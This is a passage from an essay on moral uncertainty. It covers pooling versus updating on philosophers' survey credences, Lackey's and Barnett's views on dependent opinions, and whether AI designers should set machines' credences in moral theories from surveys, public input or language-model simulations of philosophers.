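Suppose Nora, the well-read consequentialist, and Sam, who has no view, both learn that deontology leads by 50 votes among 1,500 philosophers. To pool the philosophers' credences, we assume that they average almost exactly 0.5 in each theory.

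| Credence in consequentialism | Sam | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Before the survey | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Linear pooling, with equal weight for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Votes as evidence, correlation 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Votes as evidence, correlation 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Votes as evidence, correlation 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the survey barely changes either person's credence, because the result is almost as likely if one theory is true as if the other is. Nora still drives the stranger to the interview, whereas after pooling she would keep her promise. Pooling would also lower a person's credence from 0.99 to 0.50, because her own credence is only one of the 1,501 pooled.

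Easwaran and colleagues point out that you can give people equal weight without averaging their credences. Equal weight therefore doesn't explain the difference between pooling and updating. Their rule multiplies everyone's odds together, so it makes no difference which person holds which credence. If Nora meets one philosopher at 0.6 and another at 0.4, their odds cancel and she stays at 0.8. Averaging the three credences would take her to 0.6.

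Updating on the votes and pooling give different results because they involve different assumptions about what Nora's 0.8 is based on. When she updates, she treats 0.8 as the right credence given everything she knew before, including how often people like her make mistakes. When she pools, she treats it as one more judgment of the same arguments, no better than anyone else's.

The updating model gives reason to doubt Nora's starting credence of 0.8. If she is as reliable as the philosophers in the model, her conclusion should count as one vote for consequentialism. One vote moves her from even credences to odds of 4 to 3, or a credence of 0.57. A credence of 0.8 would require her judgement to count as much as the votes of nearly five independent philosophers. If she starts from 0.57 instead, updating on the survey lowers her credence to about 0.55, close to what she gets from pooling. So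 a philosopher who claims no special insight ends up near even credences on both methods, provided the correlation is at least 0.1.

Nora may have good reason to think her judgement is worth that much, such as evidence that she catches mistakes other people miss. But the survey could weaken that reason. The model fixes philosophers' reliability in advance, whereas Nora is presumably unsure how reliable they are. An even split after so much study suggests that studying moral theory doesn't reliably lead people to the truth, and she reached her own view by studying it.

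### Lackey's challenge

The correction for dependence assumes that opinions count for less when they depend on one another. According to Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, Elga calls a version of this idea "completely uncontroversial", but the philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejected it in 2013.

Barnett illustrates the challenge with an imagined logic exam. You can't solve a problem, so you look at the answers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. You would normally go with Beth and Chad, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. It seems his answer should now count for nothing.

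Lackey replies that whether Chad's agreement adds support depends on how he copied Beth. If he checked her work first, her answer has passed a test that Anna's hasn't. If he only considered whether Beth was reliable, his decision to copy her is still some evidence that she is. Lackey calls such copying autonomous dependence and thinks it can add support. If Chad would have copied anything, he was being irrational and wasn't Beth's epistemic peer, so you can ignore him for that reason. Either way, you don't need a general rule against counting dependent opinions.

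Many philosophers' opinions probably depend on their teachers' in the autonomous way. A student who becomes a deontologist in her supervisor's seminar has usually heard objections and could have rejected the view. If Lackey is right, counting 1,500 respondents as only 10 because of who taught whom may ignore a lot of careful checking.

Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies anyone else. Dawn tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people tell it from the way the chicken struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, Barnett thinks you should be about equally confident in each answer. Once you know what one person using the strut method said, you know what the rest will say, so their agreement adds no further evidence.

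He concludes that the evidence added by a second opinion depends on how far you could have predicted it from the first. If you knew that Chad would agree with Beth whether she was right or wrong, his agreement adds no evidence. Otherwise it can add some. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. If he agrees with her, the chance that they are right is about 91%, compared with 83% on Beth's word alone and 96% if Chad were equally reliable and had worked independently.

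Barnett's account keeps the correction for dependence but changes how you should estimate *r*. Besides knowing that a deontologist had a deontologist for a teacher, you need to know how likely she would have been to accept the theory if her teacher had been wrong. If graduate students often find mistakes in their teachers' views, their agreement deserves more weight than a record of who taught whom would suggest.

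Philosophers who have never met can also be dependent in Barnett's sense. If they all test moral theories against the same reactions to a few famous cases, and those reactions are misleading, they will tend to make the same mistakes, like the people who watch how the chicken struts. But philosophers can also build reputations by disagreeing with each other, which would lower the correlation. Barnett gives an extreme example in which Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six but never make the same mistake, so whenever they agree, you can be certain they are right.

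## Whether AI designers should use the survey figures

Someone who takes her credences from a survey usually uses them to make her own decisions. An AI designer's choice of credences influences the decisions of everyone who relies on the system, and those decisions also affect people who never use it, such as a friend waiting for a user's help with a house move. Most of these people will never know what those credences are.

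Suppose a company builds an assistant that manages people's diaries, and a million users face some version of the choice between the promise and the stranded stranger. If the users decide separately and each has a 60% chance of being right, about 400,000 will act wrongly. If one system with a 60% chance of being right makes the same choice for all of them, the expected number is still 400,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. People may also take longer to notice a mistake that everybody around them is making, but once somebody notices it, the company can correct every copy with a single update.

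Small errors in the credences also have larger effects. With the stakes used earlier, an assistant with a credence of 0.70 in consequentialism always keeps the promise, and one with a credence of 0.72 always drives the stranger. The PhilPapers surveys can't determine a credence that precisely, because different ways of counting the same answers give figures that differ by much more than two percentage points.

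An AI company could give different copies of a model different credences in moral theories, so that the copies disagree roughly as much as people do. But then two users with the same problem would get different advice. In the October version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks the models to apply the same reasoning and standards to similar situations, as a matter of fairness.

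### Where proposed systems get their credences

Researchers have argued since at least 2017 that machines should be uncertain about morality, because people disagree so much about which moral theory is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) applied this idea to simple agents trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They gave each moral theory its own reward function and credence, and put the agents in small grid worlds based on trolley problems.

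An agent could add up the rewards, weighted by credence, which amounts to maximising expected choiceworthiness. But if one theory measures rewards in units a million times smaller than another's, its numbers are a million times larger and it will nearly always determine what the agent does. One of Ecoffet and Lehman's solutions is to give each theory the same number of votes to use over the course of a task, and to multiply those votes by the theory's credence. This makes a theory's influence depend on its credence and not on its units, but it can also ignore the stakes, because all of a theory's votes can be used in a task even when little is at stake according to that theory. Their other solution is to rescale each theory's preferences so that they vary by the same amount on average.

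Ecoffet and Lehman assume that someone has already set the credences, using either the designer's own beliefs or a survey of "relevant stakeholders". They cite the lack of consensus among moral philosophers only as a reason to make agents uncertain. They also suggest that an agent might one day revise its credences from experience, but it is hard to see what experience would help. An agent can observe that turning the trolley killed one person and saved five, but consequentialists and deontologists already agree about that.

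*Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) uses the public's moral preferences instead of philosophers' views. It sorts people into a few classes with distinct preferences, using a statistical model, and treats the differences between the classes as the machine's moral uncertainty.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks theories by how much stakeholders believe each one, instead of using numerical credences. In its main example, an agent can steal insulin, which is best on a utilitarian theory, or wait, which is best on a rival theory. The higher-ranked theory takes priority, even if it has only slightly more support.

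Ranking moral theories by their survey support and letting the higher-ranked theory settle conflicts would work badly with the PhilPapers figures. Among people who chose a single theory, deontology was ahead of consequentialism in 2009 and behind it in 2020, so a designer who updated the ranking would reverse every decision on which those two theories conflicted. She could rank them equally, but then the system would need another way to resolve those conflicts.

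Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, treat the credence in a theory as the proportion of people who endorse it. But they argue that a designer shouldn't copy these proportions directly into a machine, because people usually answer questions about generic cases that leave out important details. They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of insulin that dozens of diabetics will need if the blockade continues. The robot predicts that the blockade will continue, so its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin. But it has little time or computing power, and a fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade would probably end soon. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the robot should follow the deontological rule and save the patient, even if most people prefer utilitarianism.

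They are right that the robot shouldn't trust its forecast, but this is uncertainty about the facts and gives no reason to doubt utilitarianism. If 30 diabetics would die in a long blockade and none in a short one, a utilitarian robot should save the insulin only if the chance of a long blockade is above one in thirty. The robot may be bad at estimating that chance, but a utilitarian can take this into account too.

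Szabo and Modgil's method can also choose an action that every theory ranks lower, because it lets the credence in a theory differ from one action to another, depending on how reliably the machine can apply the theory to each. Suppose utilitarianism scores action A at 10 and action B at 9, while deontology scores them at 2 and 1. Both theories rank A higher. But if the credence in utilitarianism is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, then A gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and B gets 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, so the machine chooses B. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when you combine the groups, and they don't think it is necessarily a fault. It seems a good reason to keep one credence for each theory and to put the machine's ignorance into its forecasts.

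All four proposals get their credences or rankings from designers, stakeholders or the public. None of them suggests the PhilPapers figures as the source.

### The Moral Parliament Tool

A designer could also set the weights by hand. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released its Moral Parliament Tool in 2024 to help people divide money among charitable projects when they are unsure about ethics. The tool represents each worldview as a group of delegates in an imaginary parliament. The user chooses how many delegates each worldview gets and picks one of several decision procedures, and the tool calculates how to allocate the money.

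The user can set each worldview's share of the delegates to match her own credences. In a later guide, Rethink Priorities says the shares can also reflect how much weight different stakeholders should get. A user who gives a worldview 40% of the delegates may therefore mean that it has a 40% chance of being right, or that 40% of the people affected believe it. The tool does the same calculation either way, so she has to remember which she meant when she interprets the result.

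Users can start by editing one of the tool's five ready-made parliaments. But Rethink Priorities acknowledged in a funding request, *Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising*, that some users might not know how to specify their credences, and it proposed a short quiz to help them.

The PhilPapers figures could fill only part of this gap, because a worldview in the tool includes values and attitudes to risk as well as a moral theory. One consequentialist might put all her money into a project with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives, while another might prefer to save 90 people for certain. Both would give the same answer to the survey's question about moral theory.

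### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude to approach ethics without dogma, as it would an empirical question. It also asks Claude to try to have calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions (views about what morality is, such as whether there are moral facts) rather than adopt a fixed ethical framework.

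Calibration normally means that claims you give an 80% chance turn out true about 80% of the time, but credences in moral theories have no such track record. Anthropic presumably wants Claude to be no more confident than the arguments justify, but that doesn't settle how much confidence they justify. The passage gives no figures and no source for the uncertainty.

Anthropic may not want figures at all. Its central aim, according to its summary of the constitution, is for Claude to be a good, wise and virtuous agent who shows judgement in real decisions, including where people disagree about morality. A wise person might well keep the promise without calculating anything. But she would still have to weigh her friend's claim against the stranger's need, and a designer might want to know whether the weight she gave each was reasonable.

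OpenAI instead says its models should follow a "chain of command", in which some of OpenAI's rules override everything else and developers and users can change many of the others (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

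The explanation doesn't require models to have credences in moral theories, so it doesn't need a source for them. The Model Spec has changed since, but the main changes to the August 2026 version described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers and questions based on false premises.

OpenAI still has to take sides on some moral questions. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should write the plan and should not stress the need to justify the business ethically first. A consequentialist who expects the company to cause thousands of early deaths might want the model to object, while someone who cares most about people's freedom to run their own lives would want it to help. OpenAI has made helping the default. A designer who doesn't put numbers on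 moral theories therefore still has to decide how much different moral considerations should count.

### Who may decide

Even if the survey figures were accurate credences, a company might have no right to build them into a system that affects millions of people. Nobody chose the surveyed philosophers to make moral decisions for everyone else, and most of the people affected have never heard of the survey.

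This objection supports what the philosopher Iason Gabriel called democratic value alignment in 2020. Szabo and Modgil use the term for designing machines that respect the range of moral views found in human societies. On this approach, a designer would ask the public what it thinks, and philosophers' opinions would count no more than anyone else's.

The obvious reply is that the public's views are no better than philosophers' views as evidence of moral truth. Large majorities have approved of terrible things, including slavery, and their approval didn't make those things any more likely to be right. Most people have also spent less time than philosophers on the arguments for and against consequentialism. It would be strange to doubt that philosophers can tell which moral theory is true but trust the public to do so.

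Both sides can be right, because which moral theory is true is a different question from who should decide how an AI assistant acts. Engineers know better than voters how much weight a bridge will hold, but that doesn't entitle them to decide whether the town builds it. Similarly, philosophers may have better evidence about which moral theory is true without having any right to impose it. If 60% of an assistant's users are consequentialists, that could be a reason to give consequentialism 60% of the say in what the assistant does, but not a reason to think it has a 60% chance of being true.

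The separation is less clear in ethics than in engineering, because who may decide is itself a moral question. A consequentialist would favour whichever method has the best results, which might be asking a panel of experts. Many deontologists would say that people have a right to influence the rules they live under, even if they choose worse ones. So a designer who is unsure which theory is right should also be unsure how much say to give the public. But both theories give her practical reasons to consult the public, because people know things about their own lives that philosophers don't, and they will probably be more willing to accept a system they helped to shape.

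OpenAI has tried a version of this in a project it calls collective alignment. It asked members of the public to rank four possible answers to each of a set of prompts, had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared the two rankings. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation, and that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the rules. If that training made the model rank popular answers higher, the comparison would overstate how far the public agrees with the rules. OpenAI says that several changes to the September 2025 version of the Model Spec came from public input it gathered this way.

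Consulting the public doesn't produce a neutral answer either. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares the preference for balanced answers over advocacy in Anthropic's constitution to John Rawls's political liberalism, which is based on principles that people with very different views of life can all accept. But it points out that many ethical traditions put family, community or harmony ahead of individual autonomy, and asks how well the approach will work where those traditions are common. Anthropic admits that its framework isn't fully neutral. A worldwide vote would have a similar problem, because somebody would have to write the options and decide whether to count people, countries or traditions equally.

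Whatever the public thinks, a designer can still treat the PhilPapers surveys as a reason not to build a machine that acts as if one moral theory were almost certainly true. But the surveys don't establish what the machine's credences should be, or give her the authority to choose them for other people.

### Asking language models instead

Putting the PhilPapers questions to a language model would be much cheaper than running another survey. In January 2025, one informal test, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, asked five models how they would answer the questions "if you had opinions on them". One model answered that it would switch the trolley, and gave a consequentialist reason. But a different prompt might have produced a different answer, and an answer to this question doesn't establish that the model has any opinion.

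Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, asked models to predict what particular philosophers would say. They collected the PhilPeople profiles of 277 philosophers, which included details such as specialism and where each had done a PhD, and 5,281 answers these philosophers had given to the 100 questions in the 2020 survey. They gave the profiles to six models and a fine-tuned version of one of them, and had each model answer as each philosopher. They scored the answers from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept".

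| Who answered | Average variance of answers to a question | Strongest correlation between background and view |
|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

The simulated philosophers agreed with one another far more than the real ones did. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it simulated. The models also relied heavily on stereotypes. In the full PhilPapers survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian view of practical reason, while in the models' answers the gap averaged 69 points.

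Some of this may come from Shi and Haupt's use of a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer nearly every time. If 60% of philosophers accept some view and the profiles don't show which ones, the best guess for each philosopher is that she accepts it. All 277 simulated philosophers will then accept the view, even if the model has learned the 60/40 split perfectly. The same setting would turn a modest difference between specialists and others into a huge one. Shi and Haupt leave other settings to future work.

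This wouldn't so easily explain stereotypes with no basis in the survey. Four of the models predicted that philosophers of biology would be more likely than other philosophers to hold a biological view of personal identity, by 43 points on average, but the 2020 survey found no significant difference.

Shi and Haupt also tried training Llama 3.1 8B on answers from the 2009 survey. After training, the correlations between its answers to different questions were closer to the philosophers' own, but it gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on 15 questions, up from 7. Newer models may do better, since the most recent one in the study is old enough that OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in March 2026. Until somebody tests them, a designer who replaced the survey with simulated philosophers could easily mistake a model's uniform answers for a consensus among philosophers.

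Even a model that predicted every philosopher's views correctly would add no new evidence about which moral theory is true, because it would only repeat those views. The model's own view may also reflect what philosophers think, since language models learn from text that includes philosophers' books and articles, and probably discussions of the PhilPapers results. If designers count that view as another opinion, its agreement with philosophers should carry less weight the easier it was to predict.

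Suppose philosophers as a group favour one of two answers and have a 60% chance of being right. Suppose also that a model repeats their answer 90% of the time, whether or not it is correct, and otherwise reaches its own answer, which also has a 60% chance of being right. If the model's answer matches the philosophers' answer, the chance that they are right rises from 60% to about 60.5%. If the model had always reached its answer independently, the same match would have raised the chance to about 69%. A second model trained on much the same text would add even less.

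Developers also train their models in how to respond to moral questions. If Anthropic asked Claude how much credence to give each theory, the answer would partly reflect Anthropic's instruction to be uncertain. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. OpenAI contrasts ethics with mathematics, where there are objective tests of success, and says that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values.

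But a capable model could help by producing arguments. If it found a mistake in a well-known argument for deontology, philosophers could check whether it was a mistake themselves, and it wouldn't matter what text the model was trained on or how its developer had trained it.
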